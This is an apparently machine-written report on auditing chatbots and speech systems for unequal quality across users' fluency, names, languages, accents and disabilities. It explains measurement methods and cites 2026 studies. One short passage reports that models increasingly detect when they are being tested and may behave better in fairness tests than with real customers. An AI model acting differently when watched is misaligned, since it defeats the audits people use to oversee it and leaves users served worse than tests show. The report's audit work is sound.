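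Less fluent requests also got worse answers overall. Another language model rated the answers on a five-point scale, and it was given a fluent translation of each request so that the quality of the translation wouldn't affect its ratings. Each extra point of fluency on a dimension was associated with a rating 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, compared with about 0.21 points for making a model ten times larger. Going from the worst level to the best would therefore add about 0.4 points on the most influential dimension, roughly as much as using a model a hundred times larger, but only 0.12 on the least influential. Content and mechanics mattered most. Models don't reproduce a user's spelling mistakes, but the mistakes are still associated with worse answers, perhaps because they make the request harder to understand.

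Part of the effect may come from missing information rather than fluency. The description of the lowest content level includes ideas that are "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate", so a translation written to that level could leave out information the model needed. People who checked 100 of the translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning. A worse answer to a vaguer request is not unequal treatment. The result for mechanics is more convincing, because a misspelled request can still contain all the necessary information. Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, and the effects of mechanics, content and vocabulary remained. In that comparison, organisation had almost no effect, and better grammar was associated with worse answers, which is hard to explain.

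The ratings are only moderately reliable. On 100 answers, they correlated at 0.55 with the average of two human raters. A model imitating learners wrote the requests, and all of them were translated from one language. The researchers scored only the first reply. A user could often get a better answer by asking again, but that takes time that a fluent writer doesn't need.

### Names and stereotypes

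Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI use the term "first-person fairness" for fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Earlier research had mostly studied fairness towards people whom an AI system judges, such as job applicants. The researchers drew on 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT subscribers and had six OpenAI models answer them as if the user had a different name. They compared men's names with women's, and white-sounding names with Asian-, Black- and Hispanic-sounding names of the same gender.

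They found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race. This is compatible with the results for Claude and Llama, because the models were different and a first name is a much weaker cue than a paragraph in broken English. The prompts also had no answer key, so a model graded the answers on accuracy, clarity and seven other qualities. It could have missed mistakes that could be found with a key.

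The measure of stereotypes has to allow for randomness. One of the prompts asks for projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a chatbot picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. If the auditor then compares one answer to a woman with one answer to a man, in a quarter of such pairs the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a harmful stereotype. But in another quarter the man will get education and the woman engineering. The researchers therefore subtract one rate from the other:

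net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

In this example the result is zero. If the chatbot chose education 60% of the time for women and 40% of the time for men, 36% of pairs would fit the stereotype and 16% would reverse it, so the net rate would be 20%.

Across a random sample of English prompts, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. The rate varied by task and was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model named in the results, exceeded 2% on stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Rates for race were generally lower than for gender, with exceptions such as restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The results for race are less certain because the model grader agreed less closely with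 human raters about race than about gender.

A low rate could also mean that the test is too weak to find anything, so the researchers ran it on versions of four models from before reinforcement learning, the late stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Those versions had net rates roughly 3 to 12 times as high as the finished models'. For the prompt "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o mini gave Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants and gave Anthony one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model gave both of them the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

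### What OpenAI reports about newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in July, includes a smaller version of this test. The user gives a name that is more common among men or among women, the model says hello, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o rates the differences between the answers for harmful stereotypes. OpenAI selected the test's 600-plus requests because GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias on them.

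OpenAI considers these requests about ten times as hard as ordinary ones, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the bias in normal use. Dividing by ten may not be valid for a new model, because the requests target the weaknesses of GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5.6 may have different ones. If it does, the test will miss them, and the published number will be too low.

The test also covers much less than the 2024 research did. It doesn't compare results by race, and it measures stereotypes but not accuracy, clarity or refusals. For example, a model that gave women less accurate medical advice could get a perfect score. The test also uses none of the cues that made a difference in the biography and fluency experiments, such as little schooling or imperfect English.

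OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no section on bias, and neither do its appendices on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and the agents called dots. OpenAI may still run the test without publishing the results. The card reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models, but it gives this result only for all users combined, so readers can't tell whether some groups get more refusals than others.

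The omission matters more for Dots, because they work through a user's email, text messages and Slack, and so may see the user's name, writing style and much of their life story. Most of the published name tests gave the model only a first name.

### Invented users and real users

Few people give a chatbot a paragraph about their village, schooling and hobbies, as the biographies in this study do. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that a language model wrote most of the biographies and that such models tend to exaggerate, which may have exaggerated the results. For highly educated users from different countries, they wrote more realistic biographies by adapting the web pages of real doctoral students. With these, GPT-4 and Llama showed essentially no differences between countries, and Claude's SciQ accuracy was 91% to 93% for the Iranian students, compared with 69% for the less educated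 Iranian user.

Name tests have the opposite weakness. When an auditor attaches a woman's name to a man's message, the message keeps the topic and style he chose. Eloundou and colleagues list this as a limitation, since groups may differ in what they ask and how they write. If a chatbot handles some topics badly and women ask about them more often, women will get worse answers even though changing the name has no effect. A name test can therefore show that the name does no harm, but not that the chatbot serves both groups equally well.

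Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and a model that recognises a fairness test may be more careful in it than it is with customers. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the safety lab Apollo Research found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting. Those tests were about deception and sabotage, but a stock biography followed by an exam question must look at least as artificial.

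Auditors can reduce these problems by asking people from each group to write their own profiles and requests. They can then send each request with profiles from different groups, so that they compare responses to the same request while using material from real people. The bank could do this with the volunteers who test its assistant.

### When different answers are appropriate

Users want some of the differences that a matched-request test finds, such as the right name on a form. OpenAI also deliberately trains GPT-6 Astra to treat teenagers differently, for example by refusing romantic role-play with users whom it knows or predicts to be under 18. A test that counted every difference as a fault would penalise both.

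Eloundou and colleagues describe arguments for and against a chatbot adapting its answers to a user's name. A name is an unreliable guide to who someone is, so a chatbot has reason to ignore what the name suggests. But if people with certain names tend to prefer certain answers, adapting to the name could please more users on average. This argument for adapting is weak when users can say what they want. Someone looking for an Asian restaurant can ask for one, and someone who isn't may resent a chatbot assuming they are because of their name.

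Adapting to what users say about themselves is easier to defend, but for most requests only the wording, examples and level of detail should vary. The chatbot should be equally accurate for everyone and help them equally readily. If Alexei says that he had little schooling, it can reasonably explain nuclear weapons to him in shorter sentences, but it should still give him the correct answer and shouldn't refuse a question that it would answer for a professor. The answer itself should differ when the trait changes what is correct, as age does for a dose of medicine or country does for a question about tax.

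The task matters as well. In the FABLE experiments, requests with simple vocabulary tended to get answers with simple vocabulary. A learner who asks for an explanation may welcome that, but one who asks for a job application will probably want the vocabulary of a fluent speaker.

Other differences are harmless to each user but may be harmful in total. A girl who asks for a story may enjoy one about a girl. But if the girls in these stories mostly become nurses and the boys mostly become doctors, the chatbot will repeat the stereotype to millions of children without any single family noticing. An auditor can only detect this by comparing many stories.

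Even a justified difference can create a quality gap if the system applies it to the wrong people. OpenAI's protections for teenagers depend partly on predicting a user's age, so an adult the system mistakes for a teenager gets a teenager's answers. An auditor could check for this by having adults from several subgroups send the same harmless requests and counting how often the protections switch on. If adults who write simple English trigger them more often than fluent writers do, that group is more often getting answers meant for teenagers.

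## Comparing languages, dialects and accents

A matched-request test keeps the wording of a request the same and changes the user. An auditor comparing English-speaking customers with Yoruba-speaking ones has to change the wording too, so the requests need to be equally hard in both languages. The auditor can translate an existing test, commission a new one in each language, or set an open task, such as summarising a text, and judge the results.

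### How each kind of test misleads

Translating a test gives every language the same questions, which makes the scores comparable. But translated sentences often keep traces of the original's phrasing, so they differ from what a native speaker would write. Han, Mishra and colleagues warn in *DEEPSEA* (2026) that this may favour models trained on a lot of translated text.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) argues that translated tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning. The researchers took three open-weight models, each with and without a mode that writes out its reasoning first, and ranked the six versions on competition maths problems translated into other languages. The ranking nearly matched the one on English maths problems (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order), but was almost unrelated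 to how Arena's users rated the same models (−0.09). The researchers also read one model's wrong answers in 11 languages and found that most came from faulty reasoning and few from misreading the question.

This is a good reason not to choose a model for Yoruba speakers by its rank on a translated test. It matters less when the auditor compares one model's scores across languages, because the model is equally good at maths whoever is asking, so a gap must come from the language or the translation. The auditor learns less from finding no gap. Skorobogat and colleagues found that models nearly always reason in English, whatever language the question is in. A model could therefore read a question in Yoruba, work it out in English and choose the right answer without being able to write a decent letter in Yoruba.

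Tests written separately in each language avoid translated phrasing, but their questions differ between languages. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had linguists write sentences in 30 languages, half of them with a grammatical mistake, and asked models which ones were wrong. One Finnish sentence, for example, has "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of the correct "Thaimaahan". Nearly every model did no better than guessing in Japanese, while most beat guessing in Kinyarwanda. The Japanese sentences were harder for the models, so these scores don't show that models know Kinyarwanda better, and the researchers rightly refuse to rank languages by them.

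The scores are also a poor guide to everyday grammar checking, because the linguists were paid only for sentences that at least two of five models got wrong. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a sample of validated sentences not selected for difficulty, it scored 0.94.

Open tasks are closer to what people use a chatbot for, but someone has to judge the results, and language models are least reliable as judges in the languages where auditors most need them. Round-trip translation avoids this problem by having the model translate an English text into Yoruba and back, so that a grader can compare the two English versions. But the grader never sees the Yoruba, so they can miss stiff or rude phrasing that disappears on the way back, or two mistakes that cancel out. If a bank writes to its customers in Yoruba, the customers will read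 the Yoruba itself, so native speakers should check at least a sample of it.

Dialects are easy to miss when comparing languages. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a widely accepted written standard, so that linguists would agree on the right answers. They left out Kurdish, which has two competing standards, and tested Arabic only in its formal written form. These choices make the scores more reliable, but a poor guide to how well a model would serve someone who writes to the bank in Egyptian Arabic.

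### What a relative score hides

Anthropic's developer page *Multilingual support* reports Claude models' scores on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test available in 42 languages. It gives each score as a percentage of the same model's score in English. In Yoruba, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% of its English score, while Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the four models listed, reaches 87.0%.

That sounds like a B-plus, but, as with the four-fifths rule, a ratio of success rates can hide a large difference in failures. If r is the relative score and a is the accuracy in English, then

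share of wrong answers = 1 − r × a

Anthropic's table doesn't include a, so the last two columns below assume that both models get 90% right in English.

| Language | Fable 5.2, relative score | Haiku 5.5, relative score | Fable 5.2, wrong per 100 | Haiku 5.5, wrong per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Spanish | 99.8% | 98.1% | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 96.6% | 10.5 | 13.1 |
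| Swahili | 99.2% | 94.0% | 10.7 | 15.4 |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 87.0% | 11.4 | 21.7 |

On this assumption, a Yoruba speaker using Haiku 5.5 gets more than twice as many wrong answers as an English speaker. If English accuracy were 95%, the same relative score would mean about three and a half times as many, and if it were 80%, about one and a half times as many.

Guessing makes the gap look even smaller. The questions have four options, so a model that understood no Yoruba would get about 25% right, or 28% of the assumed English score. If the auditor subtracts those 25 points from the score in each language, Haiku 5.5 keeps (78.3 − 25) / (90 − 25), or 82%, of its English performance.

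The scores also leave out questions that Anthropic's safety filters blocked or that the model didn't answer. At most 1.7% of questions are missing from any one score. If Fable 5.2 were missing that many in Yoruba and none in English, counting them as failures would lower its relative score from 98.5% to 96.8%, more than doubling the gap. If they were missing only in English, the gap would disappear. Measuring Fable's gap precisely would therefore require knowing how many questions were excluded in each language. Haiku's gap is too large for the exclusions to explain.

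Anthropic ran the test at the models' highest reasoning effort. A bank that chose a faster setting might see larger gaps, since Skorobogat and colleagues found that reasoning before answering helped translation mainly in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training.

A single figure summarising results across many languages can mislead in the same way. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) criticise the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that some researchers have applied to languages, because a model that is equally bad in every language gets a perfect score. Even for the model with the best Gini coefficient in their study, the gap between its best and worst languages averaged about a third of its mean score.

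### What open tasks found in 2026

*DEEPSEA* covers 12 Southeast Asian languages and mixes exam questions with more open-ended tasks. Han and colleagues at Google took existing tests and paid professional translators to fill in the missing languages. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model overall, solved 99.2% of school maths problems in English and 96.4% in eight low-resource languages, such as Lao and Ilocano. With 250 problems per language, that is two mistakes in English and about nine in a typical low-resource language. Gemini's score for finding answers in a passage fell further, from 87.9 to 81.7 out of 100. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model, solved 93.2% of the maths problems in English and 36.2% in the low-resource languages.

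In some of these mistakes, the models clearly misunderstood the language. The word "lawas" means "week" in Ilocano but "body" in Cebuano, a related language, and several models began reasoning about health in a problem about time. Models may have lost other points because of how the tasks were scored. The passage task requires the exact words of the text, and models often wrote Western digits where a Burmese or Khmer passage used traditional numerals, which a reader might not mind. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 73.8 even in English, largely because it paraphrased instead of copying.

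Burkert and colleagues compared languages using round-trip translation, in which 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026 translated the same English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three smaller models graded how much of the meaning survived, and their average grades agreed well with those of three professional linguists on 300 examples (a correlation of 0.78). On the 50 hardest sentences, the average model scored 0.88 for German, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian, where 1 means that all the meaning survived. The translations often lost who had done what. "She dismissed his concerns" might come back as "the concerns were dismissed", which is a serious omission in a complaint.

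Models are improving fast in low-resource languages, though. Between the oldest and newest models in the study, the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in these languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 in well-resourced ones. Scores in well-resourced languages had little room to rise, which explains part of why the gap narrowed, but the best recent models reached about 0.74 in low-resource languages. Models released since June have probably narrowed the gap further.

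Skorobogat and colleagues set a harder task, in which models translated each of 200 texts through a chain of four languages and back into English. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model they tested, produced acceptable final texts 97.0% of the time for chains of well-resourced languages and 59.2% of the time for the two low-resource chains. Its pass rate was 78.5% on the African chain, which ran through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and 40.0% on the South American one, which included Quechua and Guarani. Slang and casual writing had the lowest pass rate, averaging 31% across all models and chains, so a test that used only formal prose would miss much of the problem.

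A sceptic might suspect that some languages come last in a given test by bad luck. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked this with seven open-weight models, 15 tests and 63 languages. On every test the models agreed about which languages were hard more than chance would allow. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, the median was about 0.75. They then split each score into parts:

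score = overall average + effect of the test + effect of the language + effect of the model + noise

The typical effect of a language was 7.8 percentage points on knowledge tests and 8.8 on reasoning tests. Adjusting for each language's resources, script, family and distance from English reduced the first figure to 3.5 points. Since variance is the square of these numbers, those features explain 1 − (3.5 / 7.8)², or about 80%, of the variance between languages on knowledge tests. An auditor can therefore use them to guess which languages to worry about before testing. But individual models also had unexplained strengths and weaknesses of about 5 points in particular languages, so the guess can't replace a test of the system itself.

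A customer can also pay more for an equally good answer. Models break text into short pieces called tokens, and developers usually pay per token. Burkert and colleagues found that the same Khmer text can cost about six times as much with one company's way of splitting text as with another's. Text that is split into more tokens also fills the model's working memory sooner, which a test of short questions won't reveal.

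### Why the tests disagree about the size of the gap

| Test and model | Task | Well-resourced languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU, Claude Fable 5.2 | Choose an answer | 100% (English) | 98.5% of the English score (Yoruba) |
| *DEEPSEA*, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Solve maths problems | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| *DEEPSEA*, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Find answers in a passage | 85.2 | 81.7 |
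| *M-GATE*, trend for the newest models | Translate out and back | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Four-language chains, Gemini 3 Flash | Translate through four languages and back | 97.0% | 59.2% |

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the model has to produce. Choosing an answer or working out a number requires reading the language, while translating into it also requires writing it. The choice of languages matters too. Yoruba has far more speakers than Fijian, and *DEEPSEA* classes Malay as low-resource although it closely resembles Indonesian, which has much more text.

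The round-trip tests also magnify the gap. Burkert and colleagues report results on the sentences that were hardest for strong models, because the easier ones no longer distinguished between good models. Errors also accumulate along the chains. If only the four steps into and out of Quechua and Guarani lost any meaning, and each did so equally often and independently, a 40% pass rate for the whole chain would mean about 80% for each step (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Someone who uses only Quechua would not be affected by the losses from Guarani. The pass mark widens the gap further, because one critical error deducts 25 points out of 100 and a text needs 80 to pass.

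The small gaps in the first rows come from some of the best models available, while the gaps of 8 or 9 points in *DEPART* are averages over much weaker ones. A bank that uses a cheap model should expect gaps closer to those in *DEPART*. A bank that writes letters in a low-resource language should give more weight to the translation results than to the exam scores.

### When the answer changes with the language

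A chatbot might also tell people different things depending on the language they use. For questions of fact, this is a quality gap. A voter who asks in Spanish for the registration deadline should get the same date as one who asks in English. Bilingual checkers can compare both answers with the official information. They should look for omissions as well as mistakes, because an accurate answer that gives the deadline but not where to register could still keep someone from voting.

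Questions of value have no official answer, but an auditor might ask, in each language, whether someone should give up a job to care for an elderly parent, repeat the question many times to allow for chance, and compare how often the chatbot recommends each option. Any difference may come from the translation, since words for duty and respect rarely match exactly. A second translator can catch the worst errors by translating the question back into English without seeing the original.

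Language, like a name, is a poor guide to what someone values, so the developer would have a weak case for defending any remaining difference as adaptation to local culture. People in Madrid and Lima share a language but may disagree about a great deal, and a bilingual user could get opposite advice about the same parent by switching languages. It would be safer for the chatbot to raise the same considerations in every language and let users say which matter to them.

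### The same words in different voices

For speech, the auditor can again keep the words the same and change only the voice. A synthesiser can read one sentence in several accents, but the accents may be exaggerated or unusually clear. Recordings of real people reading the same script avoid this problem, but the speakers will also differ in pace, confidence and microphone.

Neither method tests dialect. Someone who would normally say "She happy" will read "She is happy" from a script, so the test misses the errors that Mojarad and Tang traced to grammar. To test dialect, the auditor needs pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in each dialect, and people who speak both dialects to check them.

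Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, tested two models that take in and produce speech, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. They used a synthesiser to read 120 short texts in 24 voices, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and four accents, and asked the models a comprehension question about each text.

| Accent | gpt-realtime-2, correct | gemini-3.1-flash-live, correct |
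|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

For both models, the error rate with Mandarin-accented voices was about 1.9 times the rate with General American ones. Age groups also differed, with gaps of 3.2 and 2.5 points.

All the voices came from one Google synthesiser. Google's model might be unusually good or bad at understanding them, but that wouldn't explain the similar gap in OpenAI's model. A bigger worry is that the synthesiser may produce some accents less clearly than others, which would make both models perform worse on those accents. Shamsaie and Modarressi reduced this risk by transcribing every recording with software and redoing the 3.1% whose transcripts had too many errors. With six voices per accent, the exact size of the gap for real speakers is still uncertain.

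In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), one audio model showed almost no accent gap, answering multiple-choice questions in English with 78.75% to 80.5% accuracy for American, British and Indian voices. This doesn't contradict the other audit, in which Indian voices also came closest to American ones. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered the model's accuracy by up to 5.25 points, so for some voices the order mattered more than the accent. This suggests that auditors who use multiple-choice questions should try several orders before deciding whether accent affects accuracy.

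A system can also recognize every word and still give some speakers worse help. *The Voice Behind the Words* used cloned voices to ask three models for advice in six accents. Eighteen people picked the most and least helpful answers from sets of four, without knowing which accent had prompted each one. They rated answers to the Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly less helpful than answers to the US accent, although two of the models had transcribed all six accents about equally well. The answers were nearly always polite, but the poor ones tended to be short and generic. Almost none of the poor answers came from Qwen3-Omni, the best of the three models.

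When a language model rated the same answers from 1 to 5, its scores showed no significant difference between accents overall, partly because so many of them were 3s. Asking people to choose between answers was a more sensitive test. Answers to the Indian accent ranked highest, ahead of those to the US accent, which doesn't fit a simple preference for native speakers. But each accent had only one male and one female voice, so the results may reflect those particular speakers.

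### Served worse and judged worse

In these tests the speaker is the customer, so a gap means that some customers are served worse. But the speaker can also be someone the system assesses, such as a job applicant whose recorded interview it scores. The customer is then the employer, who may be happy with a system that unfairly marks some applicants down, so a customer survey would not reveal the problem.

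*Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026), a GeekWire article, describes a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers who had read the same script. A system that scored only what people said would have given them equal marks. A test of spoken English may also need to assess pronunciation, but it should do so by whether listeners can understand the speaker, and an American accent shouldn't earn extra marks. The difference in scores is harder to justify in a job interview.

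Systems also make assumptions about people without giving them a score. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, played human recordings to 12 audio models and asked for things like a story about an imaginary person for the speaker, three hobbies the speaker might enjoy, or a review of the speaker as a job candidate. For accents, they used 406 people with six first languages, all reading the same paragraph. They compared how often each kind of answer came up for each group:

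distance = 100 × (average over groups of ½ Σ |P_group − P_average|) / (1 − 1/G)

P_group is the share of a group's answers that fall in each category, P_average is the mean of those shares across the groups, and G is the number of groups. If a model suggested cooking to 60% of one group and 40% of another, and hiking to the rest of each group, the distance would be 20. The distance is 0 when the groups get identical answers and 100 when they have no answers in common.

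The average accent distance was 12.3 for hobbies and 2.3 for candidate reviews. Only one of the 12 models showed a significant effect for candidate reviews. The raw distance can mislead because small groups will differ by chance even with no bias. One model's distance of 16.4 for hobbies wasn't significant, while another's 5.6 was.

The test of candidate reviews and the University of Washington study made different comparisons, so the result for candidate reviews is less reassuring than it looks beside that study. All six of Lin and colleagues' accent groups spoke English as a second language. A model that marked all six down equally, compared with native speakers, would have had a distance of zero. An auditor looking for that kind of penalty has to include native speakers in the test. The models were also mostly small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training),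 and larger ones may behave differently.

A system that serves some speakers worse can also judge them worse, because it may mishear an applicant and mark down an answer the applicant never gave. To estimate how much of a score gap comes from mishearing, an auditor can have the system score each recording twice, once from the sound and once from its own transcript. Suppose American applicants average 80 points both ways, while Nigerian applicants reading the same script average 77 from the transcripts and 72 from the sound. Mishearing then accounts for about 3 of the 8 points, and the other 5 come from something in the voice. The split is approximate, since a model may understand speech slightly better or worse than it transcribes it. An employer could remove most of the 5 points by scoring only transcripts, but the other 3 would remain until the system got better at recognising Nigerian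 English.

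## Testing with disabled people

A test in which everyone reads the same script aloud leaves out people who can't see the script, find reading hard or can't speak clearly. Two disabled customers with the same diagnosis may have trouble with different tasks, so an auditor can organise the tests by what the customer has to do: speak to the system, rely on its description of something they can't see, or read and follow its answer.

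### Speaking

Word error rate counts every wrong, missing or added word equally, whether or not it changes the meaning. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a speaker said "how do you spell exercise" and two recognisers made different mistakes.

| Transcript | Mistakes | Word error rate | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
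| how do you feel exercise | "feel" replaces "spell" | 1/5 = 20% | 42% |
| how to spell exercise | "to" replaces "do", "you" is missing | 2/5 = 40% | 90% |

The second transcript has twice as many errors, but a voice assistant could answer it correctly. The meaning score combines several measures of similarity, weighted to match the judgments of six human readers. Over many recordings, the meaning score and word error rate rank recognisers almost identically (a correlation of −0.96), so word error rate is good enough for choosing between systems. To find out how often customers get what they asked for, the auditor should also check what the assistant did.

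With stuttered speech, the auditor first has to decide what counts as a correct transcript. If someone says "I I want to uhmm go", the transcript "I want to go" has no errors when judged against what the person meant, but is missing two of six words when judged against every sound they made. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 recognisers both ways on 3,430 clips of people who stutter. NVIDIA's Canary model had the lowest error rate for intended words, 13.9%. Another NVIDIA model had the lowest error rate for word-for-word transcription, 17.2%, but came fifth for intended words, with 27.4%. A speech therapist might want that model, but a bank's customers need Canary.

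These clips were complete recordings, so the test couldn't show whether a live assistant would stop listening during a block, when a person who stutters can't get the next sound out. It also included no fluent speakers, so it ranked the systems but didn't measure the gap in performance between fluent speakers and people who stutter.

Dysarthria is slurred or slow speech caused by weak muscle control. Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial systems in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (September 2025). The lowest word error rate among them was 0.9% for mild dysarthria, 17.7% for moderate and 51.8% for severe. But only eight people made the recordings, four of them with severe dysarthria, and average error rates among those four ranged from 49% to 78%. The researchers also left out phrases of one or two words, such as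 "yes" and "stop", which people often say to a voice assistant.

The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, has a much larger collection. It records people with Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or the effects of a stroke, and runs competitions to transcribe speakers who aren't in the training data. In the first competition, the best entry had a word error rate of 8.1%, compared with 17.8% for OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 without extra training. The second competition was accepted into the 2026 programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (Speech Accessibility Project, 2026). *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) reports that the team's best entry had a word error rate of 11.7% on the first of the second competition's two hidden test sets, compared with 21.5%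 for the official baseline.

The higher numbers don't mean that recognition got worse, because the speakers changed. People with Parkinson's disease recorded 76% of the test speech in the first competition, but they are only 13 of the 193 test speakers in the second. Their speech tends to be easier to transcribe than that of people with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. The severity of a person's speech impairment affects accuracy even more than the diagnosis does. Nguyen and colleagues tested a recogniser before and after training it on the project's recordings. They used 124 people whose speech wasn't in the training data, grouped by how many errors Whisper, a different recogniser, made on their speech. The table gives the share of characters that were wrong, on sentences that weren't in the training data either. This share is usually lower than the share of wrong words.

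| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Speakers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5% to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% |

Training helped the worst-served speakers most, but the recogniser still got nearly a third of their characters wrong. An overall average can hide this error rate if few of the recordings come from these speakers. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) reports that speech therapists rated most recordings in the first competition's data as only minimally hard to understand.

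Testing a system on sentences from its training also makes it look better than it is. For new speakers, the trained model got 2.6% of characters wrong in sentences that other people had recorded for its training, and 6.4% wrong in new sentences. Before training, the model did worse on the first group, so easier sentences don't explain the gap. A bank should write new requests for its test, even if all its testers are new.

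Telling a recogniser about the speaker's condition doesn't work as a substitute for more recordings. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ten models that were given the speaker's diagnosis, and in some runs a therapist's detailed ratings too. Four models barely changed and five got worse. The tenth improved only because it had been describing the audio instead of transcribing it, and any clear instruction fixed that. In two models examined more closely, another speaker's diagnosis and ratings had much the same effect as the right ones. Training one of those two models on recordings of impaired speech cut its word error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%.

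Deaf speakers weren't recruited as a group for any of these collections, so a bank can't use the results to judge how well its assistant understands deaf customers. The bank would have to record some deaf customers itself, including people who grew up deaf and people who lost their hearing later, since the two groups may speak differently.

Deaf people also depend on speech recognition to follow what other people say. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) reports on an American Foundation for the Blind survey of 1,735 American adults. Among those who used AI captions, 24% of deaf and hard-of-hearing people had been harmed by a caption mistake, compared with 4% of nondisabled people. One person's captions gave the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. Only 54 of the caption users were deaf or hard of hearing, so the 24% is a rough figure.

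### Seeing

The same survey covered tools that describe pictures or read printed text aloud. Of 290 blind and low-vision users, 21% said that a mistake by one of these tools had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. More frequent use may explain part of the difference, since 51% of the blind and low-vision users relied on the tools at least once a day, compared with 9% of the sighted users. The survey therefore doesn't show that the tools make more mistakes for blind people, but the higher rate of harm matters more to them.

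A blind person can't check a description against the picture as a sighted person can, so they can catch a mistake only if it sounds absurd or if they check it some other way. One participant photographed a tube of ointment, was told to chew four tablets twice a day, and noticed the mistake because ointment isn't chewed. If the tool had said to apply the ointment four times a day instead of twice, nothing in the answer would have revealed the mistake. Another participant avoided serious errors on a tax form only by checking with a human, though these tools are meant to reduce the need for such help.

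The 21% includes only mistakes that people eventually discovered, so the true share is probably higher. Unnoticed mistakes can also inflate satisfaction ratings. Disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to call the descriptions mostly accurate (59% against 52%), perhaps partly because many of them couldn't see what was wrong. Before the survey, a panel of 32 experts convened by the American Foundation for the Blind predicted that picture-description tools would make mistakes that users wouldn't notice.

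An auditor should count wrong answers given without a warning separately from cases where the tool reports that it can't tell. Suppose tool A reads 90 of 100 medicine labels correctly and gives confident wrong answers for the other 10. Tool B reads 85 correctly, asks for a better photo of 13 and gets 2 wrong. Tool A is more accurate, but a blind person is much safer with tool B. Confident wording doesn't show that an answer is right. In sciencenews.dk's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, the researcher Anders Søgaard says that the hardest questions repeatedly get the most confident answers.

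Blind testers should take the photos themselves, because in their photos a label may be blurred, sideways or half outside the frame. This also tests how well the tool helps them use the camera. Survey participants asked for instructions such as moving the phone left or right, and for the flashlight to come on automatically. Afterwards, a sighted checker can compare the tool's description with the real object, and the testers can say which errors they would have acted on.

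### Reading and attention

A correct answer can be useless to someone with dyslexia, a brain injury or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) if it is too long, too complicated or too fast. To find out which of these is the problem, the auditor can take one correct answer, such as how to dispute a card payment, and write several versions that each change one thing. A short version gives only the necessary steps, and a long one adds background. To vary complexity, the auditor changes the sentence structure and vocabulary but keeps the facts and length the same. Testers then try to do the task, and the auditor records whether they succeed, how long they take, how often they reread and how tiring they find it. Each tester should get a different task with each version, or they will remember the answer from the last one.

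Readability formulas are cheaper but easy to fool. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the years of American schooling that a text requires:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word gets a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 9.9. If a chatbot cuts every sentence in half, the grade falls to 6.0, even if the steps are in the wrong order or the reader can't tell what "it" refers to. The formula also ignores length, so a thousand easy sentences score as well as three.

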